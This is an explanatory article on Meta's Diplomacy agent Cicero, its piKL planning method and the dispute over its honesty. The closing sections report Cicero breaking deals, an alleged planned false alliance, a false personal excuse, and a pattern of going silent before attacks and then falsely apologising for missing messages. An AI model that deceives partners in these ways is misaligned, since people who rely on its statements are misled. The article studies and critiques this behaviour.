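# Mike Lewis, Cicero and the case for AI that cooperates with people

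## Diplomacy, Cicero and what was claimed for it

Cicero is an AI agent that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Researchers at Meta presented it in November 2022, after it finished near the top of an online league against people who did not know that one of the players was a machine. Meta described the result as a breakthrough in cooperative AI, the field that studies how AI systems can find and keep mutually beneficial arrangements with people and each other. Mike Lewis, a specialist in natural language processing, was one of the paper's four corresponding authors. Whether Meta's description is justified depends a good deal on the kind of cooperation the game requires.

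### The game

Diplomacy is set on a map of Europe and starts in 1901. The players run Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey, and compete for 34 scoring territories called supply centers. A player who holds 18 of them wins outright. Each army or fleet can hold its ground, move to a neighboring region or support another unit, and fleets can also carry armies across water. All units are equally strong, so an attacker needs another unit's support to dislodge a lone defender. The supporting unit may belong to a different player.

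In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the *Science* paper that introduced Cicero, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues illustrate the bargaining with an exchange between Cicero, playing Austria, and Italy. Austria wants to move an army from Vienna to Bohemia and asks for support from the Italian army in Tyrolia. In return, Italy asks for support for its unit in Greece, which is about to move into Bulgaria. Austria agrees and says it has ordered its army in Serbia to support that move. If both sides do as they said, each attacks with the strength of two units instead of one.

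The other five players cannot hear the conversation, and no rule penalizes a broken promise. Since all seven players submit their orders at the same time, Italy learns what the Serbian army did only after the Tyrolian army has given its help. Austria could instead have sent the Serbian army into Bulgaria, where two equally strong units would have collided and neither would have got in. Austria's incentive to keep its promise is that Italy can give its goodwill and the Tyrolian army's help to another player on the next turn.

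A player in Diplomacy needs allies to make progress but cannot share an outright win with them. Most games end without an outright winner, and the players then agree on a draw or a scoring rule divides the points. In the league where Meta tested Cicero, games ended after the game year 1908, and each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of the number of supply centers they held. If the five surviving players finished with 10, 8, 8, 4 and 4 centers, the leader would take 38% of the score and the two smallest powers about 6% each. Under such a rule, helping an ally grow can reduce a player's own share.

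Players call the game with free conversation full-press Diplomacy, and the silent variant no-press.

### Why cooperative AI wanted a test like this

Most of AI's famous victories over people came in two-sided, zero-sum games such as chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft. One side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have nothing to negotiate. Pluribus, which beat professionals at multiplayer poker in 2019, is a partial exception, though Bakhtin and colleagues point out that poker gives players few opportunities to cooperate.

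Modern agents for such games usually have a policy, which gives the probability of each action a player might take in a given situation, and a value function, which is a learned estimate of how well a player will finish from a given position. Agents can improve both through self-play, in which they play against copies of themselves. Alternatively, they can learn from people through behavioral cloning, which trains an imitation policy to predict what people did in recorded games.

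In finite two-player zero-sum games that favor neither side, certain self-play methods converge to a policy that no opponent can beat on average. This guarantee doesn't hold when players can help one another. An agent that trains with copies of itself may learn habits that work well with those copies but make no sense to a human partner, and more computing power does not fix this. Cicero addressed the problem with piKL, a planning method that looks for strong moves while staying close to how people play.

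Cooperation with people was therefore a research problem of its own, but much of the existing work had avoided the difficulty of partners whose interests partly conflict. Some researchers assumed a central controller directing perfectly cooperative agents. Others used games in which the partners want the same outcome, such as the card game Hanabi and Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen. In a 2021 *Nature* article that Bakhtin and colleagues quote, Allan Dafoe and colleagues argued that real relationships "almost always involve a mixture of common and conflicting interests". They traced bargaining, mistrust, deception and the difficulty of making credible commitments to that mixture, and proposed Diplomacy as an environment for studying it.

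Programs had played Diplomacy for decades, but either in silence or by exchanging proposals in a fixed format. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was also working on the game. Two weeks after Cicero's debut, Bachrach and Kramár (2022) reported in *AI for the board game Diplomacy* that artificial agents cooperate better when they can negotiate, and that punishing broken promises helps keep them honest. Their agents dealt with other agents, whereas Meta wanted one that could talk with six human strangers.

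### Mike Lewis and the making of Cicero

Lewis came to the project from language research. According to his Meta AI staff biography, he did a doctorate at the University of Edinburgh on the semantics of language and postdoctoral work at the University of Washington before joining Facebook AI Research in Seattle. *Deal or No Deal?*, a 2017 paper on which he was first author, described agents that learned to bargain in English with a single partner over how to divide a few objects. Bakhtin and colleagues cite it partly as a warning, because agents trained by self-play did well at the task while their language became uninterpretable. Lewis returned to that problem in a 2021 paper with Athul Paul Jacob and Jacob Andreas on how the meanings of words drift during such training. He also led the 2020 work on BART, which pretrains language models by having them restore damaged text. Cicero's dialogue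 model started from that kind of pretraining.

His share of the work on Cicero is harder to isolate. The *Science* paper lists its 26 authors alphabetically, and its contribution statement puts Lewis among the 19 who developed the algorithms, code and experiments, and among those who wrote the text. He was a corresponding author, along with Noam Brown, Emily Dinan and Adam Lerer. In a video on the project's website, Meta AI's *AI at Meta presents Cicero*, Lewis explains the agent's dialogue, while Brown and Anton Bakhtin explain its strategy. Lewis is not an author of the papers that introduced piKL and Diplodocus, an earlier no-press agent by some of the same researchers. LLMpeople's *Mike Lewis*, a directory entry last reviewed in March 2026, lists him at Meta AI.

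The finished agent combines a strategic module with a language model. The strategic module predicts what every player will do, based on the board and the conversations so far, and chooses Cicero's moves. The language model, which at 2.7 billion parameters was small even for 2022, writes messages based on the moves planned for Cicero and the player it is talking to. It learned how Diplomacy players write to each other from 40,408 games recorded on webDiplomacy.net, which contain nearly 13 million messages. Filters then discard messages that look nonsensical, contradict the plan or reveal too much.

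### The league test

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in a league on the same website. The "blitz" format gave players five minutes to negotiate each turn, which allowed a game to finish within two hours. Over 72 hours of play, Cicero sent 5,277 messages, about 130 per game, and met 82 different opponents.

Cicero's mean score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its opponents. An even share among seven players would be 14.3%, so Cicero took a little under twice its share. Bakhtin and colleagues describe the result as more than double the opponents' average, which is also correct, but every point Cicero gained lowered that average. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. It came second among the 19 who played five or more, which is a better comparison because luck matters less over more games.

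Cicero won an eight-game tournament within the league that had 21 participants. This is the weaker piece of evidence because the ranking favored people who played often. Participants could enter up to six games and were ranked by the average of their best three, but only six of the 21 played five or more.

No player could see the others' usernames. The website tells its users that it takes part in AI research, but the team waited until the research was over to tell these players that an AI agent had been in their game. It did so because it wanted to see whether the agent could pass for a person and feared that players would treat a known machine differently. In earlier no-press experiments, several people had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it. In the league, one player remarked in a chat after a game that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the suspicion went no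 further.

In a question-and-answer session on Reddit in December 2022, team members posting as MetaAI_Official said that members of the online Diplomacy community had designed the league, and that it drew both newcomers and people with good tournament records. They said the team had originally planned to use games with 24 hours per turn, but chose short turns because a single slow game can take months and they could not collect enough of them. In slow games, people write longer messages and have time to question a bot about its mistakes. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure helped Cicero's errors pass unnoticed. The "human-level" play of the paper's title is therefore a strong result in fast games against a mixed field, but it does not show how Cicero would fare against experts with a day to think.

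### The reception in 2022

Meta's own claims went further. Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, called an agent that could play Diplomacy at a human level "a true breakthrough for cooperative AI". In a summary titled "AI masters Diplomacy", the editor at *Science* saw "far-reaching implications" for the field. Meta AI (2022) wrote in its launch post that Cicero negotiated so well that people "often favored working with CICERO over other human participants". That last claim is the closest to cooperation, but the league's scores and ranks do not measure whether people preferred working with Cicero.

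Researchers outside the project were impressed too. *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022), a *Science* news story republished by USC ICT, a University of Southern California institute, quotes Yoram Bachrach of DeepMind, who had worked on Diplomacy but not on Cicero. He spoke of "spectacular new results" and called the game "an exceptional environment for studying cooperative AI". Zhou Yu, who studies dialogue systems at Columbia University, found it very exciting that an agent could reach human parity in a game of language and negotiation.

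Most of the hoped-for practical uses were assistants. Brown suggested software that helps consumers negotiate a better price for a plane ticket. Meta imagined an assistant that could teach somebody a new skill through a long conversation, and video game characters that understand what a player wants. On its project website, Meta also suggested agents that negotiate on people's behalf in the virtual worlds it was then building. Meta acknowledged in its newsroom announcement, *CICERO*, that the agent was "only capable of playing Diplomacy".

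Cicero's admirers praised it for different things. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a later study of Cicero's play, sets out to test press reactions that include a *Washington Post* line crediting the model with skill at "negotiation and trickery". The team claimed nearly the opposite, that it had reached human level with an agent that was largely honest and helpful to the people it talked to. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, a forum post from December 2022, quotes Lewis's account that Cicero is "designed to never intentionally backstab" and that its messages match the moves it plans at the time, although it sometimes changes those plans. An ally who has already acted on the earlier message may see little difference between this and a backstab, so it is unclear whether Cicero was honest in a sense that would matter to a partner.

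The other dispute was over why Cicero won. Jonathan Gratch, who studies negotiation agents at the University of Southern California, called the work "impressive" and "important" but doubted how much the dialogue, as opposed to the planning, had contributed. He pointed to the roughly 10% of messages that experts had rated as inconsistent with Cicero's plan or with the board. "That suggests it's saying a lot of crap," he told *Science*. The ratings are slightly better than his remark suggests. In a sample of 126 game situations, experts found that about 13% of messages were inconsistent with the state of the board and 7% with the plan, but they judged the messages before the filters had removed any.

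A direct test of Gratch's doubt would have been to enter a silent Cicero in the same league and compare the scores. In the Reddit session, MetaAI_Official confirmed that the team had not run this experiment with people, because it expected them to find a silent player frustrating, refuse to cooperate with it and quickly recognize it as a machine. That expectation is a reason to think conversation matters in Diplomacy, but it doesn't show how much of Cicero's success came from cooperating with people and how much from out-planning them.

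## Why planning around human behavior counted as an advance

Cicero's cooperation with people is hard to separate from its ability to out-plan them, because it starts every plan by predicting what the people in the game will do. The best technical argument for calling the agent a milestone rests on how it makes that prediction. Some of its developers had already tried self-play in Diplomacy without a model of human behavior, and it had failed.

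### What went wrong with self-play

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), by four researchers who later worked on Cicero, introduced DORA, an agent that learned silent Diplomacy without seeing any human games. It became superhuman in a two-player version, but in the seven-player game the result depended on the other players. An agent trained on human games lost by a wide margin when it played against DORA agents, yet a single DORA agent did no better than average against agents trained on human games.

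DORA's habits evidently worked only when the other players shared them. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) compare the problem to that of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the existing human custom even if self-play among cars would have settled on a different rule. Silent Diplomacy has customs too. Players often signal that they want an alliance by ordering a unit to support a neighbor's, and an agent that has never encountered this custom will neither send the signal properly nor understand it.

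Meta later entered DORA in a no-press tournament with people. It scored 13% over 50 games, slightly less than an even share, and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. Three expert players reviewed its games without knowing which agent they were watching, and all rated it poorly. They complained that it picked fights with neighbors whose help it needed and attacked too many players at once. One noted that it made no allowance for vindictiveness. It had trained against copies of itself, so it presumably had little chance to learn about revenge.

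Simpler remedies than the one Meta chose had their own problems. Starting self-play from an imitation policy helped somewhat, but the agent drifted away from human play as training went on. An agent that only imitates people stays compatible with human play but tends to play worse than the people it learned from, because it copies their moves without the planning behind them.

### How piKL predicts a player

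piKL treats each player as someone who wants a good result but rarely strays far from what people usually do in the same position. In mathematical terms, each player looks for the policy π that maximizes

U(π) = u(π) − λ·KL(π‖τ)

Here u(π) is the score the player can expect from π, given what everyone else does. The anchor policy τ is the imitation model's estimate of how people would play. KL(π‖τ), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from that estimate. It is the average of the logarithm of how many times more likely each action is under π than under τ, with each action weighted by its probability under π. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and becomes large when π favors moves that people almost never make. The anchor strength λ sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

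If the other players' behavior is fixed, the policy that maximizes U has a simple form:

π(a) ∝ τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ)

Q(a) is the expected score of action a, and ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to one. The formula starts with each action's human probability and raises or lowers it according to the action's expected score. Increasing an action's expected score by λ multiplies its odds by e, or about 2.7.

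In Diplomacy, all seven players try to anticipate one another, so piKL updates its predictions in repeated rounds. In each round it calculates Q for every player against the current predictions for the others, applies the formula, and averages the new policies with those of all earlier rounds. The newest policy counts for 1/t of the average in round t. Without averaging, the predictions could swing back and forth. For example, an expected attack would lead the neighbor to defend, the defense would make the attack pointless, and the neighbor would then stop defending. Cicero ran 256 rounds for each prediction.

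Jacob and colleagues proved that, for any number of players, the resulting policy stays within a bounded divergence of the anchor, and that this bound shrinks as λ grows. Their guarantee about strength covers only two-player zero-sum games, so they needed experiments to find out whether piKL would play Diplomacy well.

### An ally who has promised to retreat

To illustrate the formula with an invented example, suppose England has promised France that it will withdraw a fleet. Given the conversation, the imitation model predicts that England will retreat with probability 0.8 and attack with probability 0.2. With everyone else's moves fixed, England's expected score is 0.20 if it retreats and 0.25 if it attacks, on a scale where an outright win is worth 1 and an even share is about 0.143.

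With λ = 0.1, retreating gets a weight of 0.8 × exp(2), or 5.91, and attacking gets 0.2 × exp(2.5), or 2.44. The predicted chance of an attack is 2.44 / (5.91 + 2.44), or 29%. The other rows of the table change one number at a time.

| Anchor (retreat / attack) | λ | Predicted chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.1 | 29% |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.01 | 97% |
| 0.2 / 0.8, after a hostile message | 0.1 | 87% |

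The first answer is 29%, rather than 20% or 100%, because attacking 29% of the time gives England the highest utility U. If England keeps to the anchor of 20%, its expected value is 0.210, with no penalty. If it attacks for certain, its expected value is 0.25, but a penalty of 0.161 reduces that to 0.089. Attacking 29% of the time gives 0.212 after the penalty.

With λ = 0.01, England's promise barely affects the prediction, because the gain from attacking is five times λ. It isn't obvious which λ suits a stranger, and a later variant of the method avoids having to choose one value. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) drew λ from a probability distribution in every round. They interpreted each value as a type of player, from those who play much as people usually do to those who take the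 best move available.

Cicero used six values between 0.001 and 0.3, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Averaged over all six, the predicted chance that England attacks is about 68%, ignoring Cicero's adjustment for how uncertain the position was. Cicero thus predicted a fairly high chance of attack from a partner with a lot to gain. The gain here, 0.05, is more than a third of an average player's score.

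### From predictions to Cicero's own move

Messages affect Cicero's planning through the anchor, because the imitation model uses them to estimate what people will do. In an example from the *Science* paper by Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero is playing France, has been fighting England, and proposes a truce. If England agrees, Cicero predicts with 85% confidence that England's fleet will leave the English Channel, and it pulls back its own fleet. If England replies that it can't trust Cicero, the predicted chance of an English attack is about 90%, and Cicero attacks Edinburgh while its armies stay to guard the coast. In another version, England agrees but also wants Cicero to vacate Kiel and Holland. Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies on the coast, since leaving would make it too vulnerable.

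Cicero accounts for possible lies when it predicts other players' moves, without a separate step for detecting them. A promise makes the promised move more likely in the anchor policy, and piKL then lowers that probability if the sender would do better by breaking the promise.

These conversations are also private. If Cicero, as Italy, discusses a move to Venice with Austria, its prediction for France should stay the same, because France has not heard about it. Cicero therefore runs piKL separately with each of the other six players, using only the board, recent moves and the messages it has exchanged with that player. A faster model that ignores dialogue fills in the remaining five players' orders. Those players may have made deals that Cicero doesn't know about, so it samples 1,000 combinations of orders and gives more weight to those in which the players' moves fit together in familiar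 ways.

Having predicted everyone else, Cicero chooses the action with the highest value of

u(a) + λ·log τ(a), with λ = 0.003

In this formula, τ(a) is the probability that a person in Cicero's position, after the same conversations, would choose action a. Suppose τ is 0.8 for a move Cicero has promised and 0.1 for a rival move. The promised move's advantage is 0.003 × log(0.8/0.1), or about 0.006, which is about 4% of an average player's score on the scale used above. Cicero breaks the promise if the rival move raises its expected score by more than 0.006.

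Bakhtin and colleagues deliberately chose a small λ so that Cicero would depart from the most likely human move when that move was poor, and prefer consistency with its messages when several moves were about equally good. The anchor therefore shapes Cicero's predictions of other players much more than it constrains Cicero's own moves. Any stronger reason to stay loyal to an ally has to come from the value function, which takes the board and recent moves as input but not the dialogue. Its estimates can reflect the exposed border that a betrayal leaves Cicero with, but it has no direct information about how angry the betrayed player is.

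The value function also had to fit human play. The recorded games were too few to train a good one, since they provided only about 100,000 final results, and a final result is a very noisy guide to the value of any one position. Ordinary self-play would have valued positions as if DORA-like agents would finish the game. The team instead used piKL within self-play, with an anchor that stayed fixed throughout training. This anchor covered all seven players' orders jointly, so it reflected the coordination that people arrange in conversation without the team having to simulate any conversations. Against six imitation agents, Cicero averaged 32.0% with the resulting value function and 25.8% with one trained only on human games.

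### How well it worked with people

The first evidence for piKL came from predicting human moves. In 226 recorded no-press games, Jacob and colleagues found that piKL with λ = 0.1 predicted people's orders about as accurately as the imitation policy did, and it scored 1.4 times as much in play. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders. With λ = 0.001, piKL beat planning without an anchor by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy, so a light pull toward human play made the agent stronger.

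The same paper applied the idea to chess and Go, using a standard search method that similarly favors moves an imitation policy would choose. Accuracy in predicting human moves rose only slightly, from 53.2% to 54.3% for strong amateur chess players and from 57.8% to 58.5% for Go professionals. Playing strength improved much more, and the search won more than 85% of its games against imitation alone.

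Diplodocus was the first of these agents to play against a large number of people. In the tournament that exposed DORA's weakness, 62 people played 200 no-press games, each with six people and one agent. The people knew that one player was an agent but not which one. Two versions of Diplodocus, trained with different ranges of λ, played 50 games each and finished first and third by Elo, a rating that adjusts for opponents' strength. Their average scores were 27% and 26%, each with a standard error of four percentage points. The human who finished second averaged 25% over only 13 games.

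Those margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, as its developers acknowledge. They are also too wide to show clearly that it was better than BRBot, which was trained to play the best response to an imitation policy and finished sixth with 23%. Games among programs give better evidence for that comparison. In those, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28% and BRBot scored 18%, with standard errors of one point.

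The three experts who reviewed DORA also said which of the four agents in the tournament they would most like to cooperate with, and all of them named a version of Diplodocus. Their answers bear more directly on cooperation than the scores do, but the experts disagreed about nearly everything else. Two preferred Diplodocus-Low, one of them partly because its changes of alliance seemed predictable, and therefore "potentially exploitable". That expert least wanted to work with Diplodocus-High. The third expert considered Diplodocus-High the best partner and rated Diplodocus-Low's ability to cooperate as poor.

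Stronger evidence about cooperation comes from the card game Hanabi. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) used piKL to model players at several skill levels, then trained an agent to play well with those models while staying close to human habits. They also added another search during play to catch serious mistakes. Paired with strangers of mixed ability and given no practice games, the agent did better than human experts in the same role. With expert partners, it also outperformed an agent trained as a best response to a model that only imitated human play. However, Hanabi players have no reason to betray each other, so the experiment tests shared conventions but not the conflicts of interest that make Diplomacy difficult.

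### Is it a general method?

Three days after Meta announced Cicero, the scientist and author Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published an assessment that Communications of the ACM later carried. They were impressed, and called Cicero's integration of language and action by far the deepest of any AI system to date. But they attributed its success to careful engineering, with many specialized modules and training sets that experts had partly built by hand, and called it "hardly a poster child for simply making ever bigger models".

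Marcus and Davis also doubted that much of Cicero would transfer. They guessed that it would need retraining almost from scratch to handle a map of Europe in 1400 or units that travel by air, changes that a person who knows Diplomacy could probably cope with. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for board games, could learn Go on a larger board with little new human work because it generates its own games, but a new version of Cicero would require people to play another 125,000 games first.

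This objection is convincing about Cicero as a piece of software, because its message filters, board encoding and rules for when to speak are all specific to Diplomacy. It is weaker against piKL, which needs only an anchor, a way to estimate values and a list of possible actions, and which had already been useful in Hanabi. The contrast with scale is also less clear than it seems. Cicero's language model was small, but its self-play used up to 448 graphics processors, according to *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025).

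DipLLM, the agent in that paper, shows that a general language model can replace much of the specialized machinery. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, to choose orders for one unit at a time. Against a pool of other programs, DipLLM averaged 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%. The researchers report that DipLLM needed only 1.5% of Cicero's training data, though they estimated the amount of Cicero's data from its processor use because the Cicero paper gives no exact figure.

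All of these games were no-press, and none involved people. In the main comparison the agents played without search, so Cicero lacked the planning that distinguishes it. When Xu and colleagues restored Cicero's search, DipLLM still won more than one game in seven, the share expected if the agents were equally strong. But DipLLM had learned from action values that piKL calculated using a human imitation policy as the anchor. Its success therefore supports the planning method, while suggesting that Cicero's custom-built networks weren't necessary.

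The claim to generality holds only for games and tasks that closely resemble them. Chess, Go, Hanabi and Diplomacy all have exact rules, a numerical result and large archives of human play. The harder cases that Marcus and Davis gave, such as agreeing on a work schedule or planning a wedding, have no agreed score or list of legal moves. The need for human data is the hardest condition to remove, because anchoring to human play makes the method human-compatible. Using it for salary negotiations would first require collecting thousands of recorded negotiations and finding a way to score the outcome for each side.

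## Whether Cicero was an honest partner

An agent that predicts people well can find deals that suit both sides, but its partner must also be able to rely on what it says. Meta's team called Cicero largely honest, while its best-known critics called it an expert liar. Much of the disagreement comes from how Cicero turned plans into messages and what happened to its promises after it sent them.

### From a plan to a message

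Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the process with a conversation in which Cicero, playing England, asks France whether they should both move into the English Channel and block each other. France declines because it needs to go from Brest to the Mid-Atlantic to guard against Italy. Cicero's planner then chooses to move from London to the North Sea. The language model receives that move and France's, then writes, "Okay, I'll move to North Sea then."

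The intent is this pair of moves, and each is calculated differently. Cicero's move is the one it would play if the turn ended at that moment. For the partner's move, the planner considers moves that the partner might plausibly make and that people might plausibly discuss at that point, then picks the one that benefits Cicero most. Cicero's messages can therefore be honest about its own move while nudging the partner toward one that helps Cicero, as in most bargaining.

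An intent also covers moves in the following turn, which a model trained on human games predicts instead of the planner choosing them. Cicero's promises of help next season therefore reflected a guess about what a person in its position would have in mind, whereas its messages about the current turn reflected a plan.

The language model writes several candidates for each message, which then go through a series of filters. The nonsense filter consists of 16 classifiers that the team trained to tell human messages from damaged ones, such as messages with the wrong place names or numbers. In the league it threw out 53% of what the language model wrote.

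The intent filter estimates the probability of Cicero's planned move before and after adding a message to the conversation, and discards the message if that probability drops noticeably. An offer of support to a neighbor Cicero is about to attack should fail this test. However, the filter caught only 65% of the contradictory messages in the team's calibration set, which contained just 20.

The value filter predicts how the recipient would respond to each of eight candidate messages, and how well Cicero's planned move would then turn out. If the candidates differ enough, it discards the worst three. The team set the threshold so that this would happen about 15% of the time. They worried that an honest agent gives too much away, like a player of rock-paper-scissors who announces rock. An honest warning of an attack would score badly because the victim could prepare for it.

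### How the language model learned to follow a plan

To train a model that writes messages from intents, the team needed an intent for every message in its archive of human games. The moves that players went on to make did not always match their messages, because people lie and change their plans. If the team had used those moves as the intents, examples of players who promised support and then attacked would have taught the model to write friendly promises when it was planning an attack.

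To deal with this, the team first looked for signs of lying. For each turn, a dialogue model estimated how likely a player was to receive a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" at the start of the next turn. The team dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores and trained a second model on the remaining "truthful" turns to predict players' moves from their conversations. This second model then labeled each message in the archive with the moves it would predict if the conversation ended there. To make the prediction follow the message closely, the team added an invented exchange in which both players confirmed their orders. On a small hand-labeled test set, 97% of the labels matched the message's content, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

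Only the labeling model learned from the truthful subset. The model that wrote Cicero's messages trained on both honest and dishonest messages, but a false promise of support was now usually labeled "support", so the model could learn from it how an honest player would phrase the same offer.

Two Diplomacy experts then rated messages from three versions of the language model in 126 game situations. They had co-authored the paper and chosen the situations for being interesting, but they didn't know which version had written each message.

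| Share of messages rated | Language model alone | With game state | With game state and intent (Cicero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the game state | 62% | 84% | 87% |
| Consistent with the plan | 76% | 83% | 93% |
| High quality | 21% | 29% | 37% |

Intents clearly helped, particularly in keeping messages consistent with the plan. But the bare language model scored 76% on that measure without seeing the plan, presumably because many Diplomacy messages are vague enough to fit almost any move. The experts also judged each message against Cicero's plan when it wrote the message, so their ratings don't measure whether Cicero kept its word.

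### The designers' case

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". In the team's Reddit session, MetaAI_Official acknowledged that Cicero doesn't always follow through on what it has discussed, but said it "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Andrew Goff, a leading Diplomacy player who worked on the project, said Cicero had only ever "lied" by accident. He had watched its plans alongside its messages, and said it meant the messages when it sent them and then changed its plan.

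The best-known form of the claim, that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab", comes from a 2022 Twitter post by Lewis, not from the *Science* paper. Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues, who made the main case against Cicero's honesty in *AI Deception* (2023), cite that post but attribute the claim to the *Science* paper's authors as a group. The revised version of *AI Deception* credits Lewis by name. His critics do not quote his qualification that Cicero sometimes changes its plans, but they do respond to it.

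Lewis's claim that Cicero's messages match its current plans is fair for moves in the current turn, apart from the contradictions the intent filter missed. It doesn't hold for promises about later turns, because Cicero had no plan for those turns.

In Vice's *Meta’s Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, Goff also said that Cicero "performs better when it doesn't lie" and had learned this just as the best human players do. He may be right about the performance, although Bakhtin and colleagues report no games in which a lying version of Cicero played against people. But Cicero can't have learned this as a person would, because its self-play included no conversation. The team decided that Cicero should be honest and built that into the way it wrote messages.

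### The case that Cicero deceived people

Park and colleagues define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in others to achieve some outcome other than telling the truth. An AI system can meet this definition without having beliefs or intentions, if its behavior regularly creates false beliefs and the pursuit of something other than truth, such as winning, explains the pattern. They count a commitment as honest only if the speaker makes it honestly and then upholds it. In the version that the journal *Patterns* published in May 2024, they concede that the word "systematic" is subjective.

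Park and colleagues' most serious example is a planned false alliance. In the 2023 version, Cicero, playing France, agrees with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promises to defend England against any such invasion and, once England is convinced, tells Germany that they are ready to attack. They say Cicero won this game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Similarly, in the 2024 version, Cicero offers to support England's move from the North Sea to Belgium, then attacks England in Belgium instead. They argue that a change of mind can't explain such a sequence, because Cicero approached England only after planning the attack with Germany.

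They are right that a single change of mind isn't enough. Cicero would have had to abandon the attack, make England a sincere offer and then return to the attack, all within the turn. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, grants that this is technically possible, since Cicero recomputed its plan whenever it sent or received a message. But the post rejects this as an absurd way to think about deception.

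Cicero's design allows two other explanations. The intent filter may have missed a message that contradicted the plan. Or the message to England may have been based on an outdated plan. To keep up with five-minute turns, the team ran each of Cicero's conversations on a separate machine, which restarted its work only when the player in that conversation sent a message. Bakhtin and colleagues note that messages could therefore lag slightly behind what other players had said.

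A transcript of messages and moves can't show which of these happened. None of them requires a plan to plant a false belief, so the evidence doesn't support the word "premeditated." Cicero's design still made such an outcome more likely than necessary. The value filter favored messages that would lead the recipient to act in ways that suited Cicero's planned move, but it did not check whether those messages were true. If a false promise got past the intent filter, the value filter would tend to keep it.

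The broken deals are easier to explain, because nothing in Cicero stored an agreement as an obligation, and a modest gain in expected score was enough to outweigh one. In one game, Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops and soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another, playing Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. Cicero could make a promise sincerely and break it a turn later, as Lewis's qualification implies.

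When Russia asked why Cicero had attacked, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to take easy gains in Turkey and then betray it. This may not have been the real reason, because the language model received only the planned moves, not the planner's reasons for them. Bakhtin and colleagues list explaining Cicero's actions among the things that the planned moves could not control. If the answer matched the planner's prediction, that was partly luck. Meta nevertheless pointed to such explanations as a strength. According to Vice, a company video presented Cicero as apologizing for its aggressive moves and giving the tactical reasons for them.

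The plain falsehood came after Cicero's servers had been down for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it replied, "I am on the phone with my gf". Park and colleagues suggest that this may have increased the player's trust, and an appendix to their 2023 version attributes the message to Cicero's goal of winning. A simpler explanation is that people write such things in online games. The team knew that the language model invented details about personal life and blocked roughly 100 words and phrases to reduce the problem, but this excuse got through. Meta had deliberately allowed the false impression that Cicero was a person for the sake of the experiment, and the excuse supported it.

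Meta responded briefly to the critique in May 2024, telling the news agency AFP that Cicero was purely a research project, trained only to play Diplomacy, and that it had no plans to use the work in its products. It did not dispute the examples. The team's substantive defense is still its 2022 claim that Cicero meant its messages when it sent them. That defense works for the broken deals but is strained for the false alliance. It doesn't apply to the message about a girlfriend, which wasn't based on any plan.

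A few chosen examples also can't show that Cicero deceived people systematically. That requires counting how often its moves didn't match its messages, which *More Victories, Less Cooperation* later attempted.

### Silence, then an apology

A more damaging account came from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player and co-author of the *Science* paper. His recollections appear in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of surprising AI behavior published in August 2026. Zijlstra agrees that Cicero generally did not lie about its moves. But once it had decided to attack a partner, or to do something else the partner would clearly resent, it stopped writing to them. It sometimes also stopped writing when an ally rejected its plan and proposed one that was worse for Cicero.

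In Zijlstra's explanation, the language model wrote messages that were honest about the plan, and the value filter rejected all of them. This doesn't quite fit the published design, in which the value filter removes only three of eight candidates. The other filters may have removed the rest. The language model also had trouble with hostile plans, because people seldom announce their attacks and it had few examples to learn from. A separate model decided whether Cicero should write to a player at all. Whatever the exact cause, Cicero made a sincere promise, then changed its plan without telling the partner, who was still relying on that promise.

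If the two were still working together, Cicero would quite often open the next turn with an apology such as "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time", and say that it would otherwise have changed its orders. In the cases Zijlstra describes, this was untrue. Cicero had stayed silent because an honest reply would have hurt its position, and it had made the move it preferred. He says the partner often accepted the move as an understandable mistake and went on cooperating, which left Cicero better off than before. The trick worked less well when Cicero repeated it with the same player.

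Zijlstra suspects that Cicero learned the apology from its training data, where people often say something similar after a silence. The intent filter checks a message only against Cicero's move for the current turn, so it could not be expected to stop an apology about the previous turn.

This fits Park and colleagues' definition of deception better than their own examples do. The behavior recurred, it gave partners a false belief about why Cicero had let them down, and it helped Cicero in the game. The evidence is one person's recollection, without counts or transcripts. It also doesn't show that Cicero discovered the tactic by trial and error, as Dharna and colleagues imply when they write that it learned to exploit the communication phase. The supplement to the *Science* paper describes two components that could together produce this behavior: a language model that imitates human excuses,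 and a filter that the team added to stop Cicero from revealing too much. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* likewise cites Cicero as a system that learned to hide information without an explicit model of its opponent, although the value filter worked by predicting what the recipient would do.

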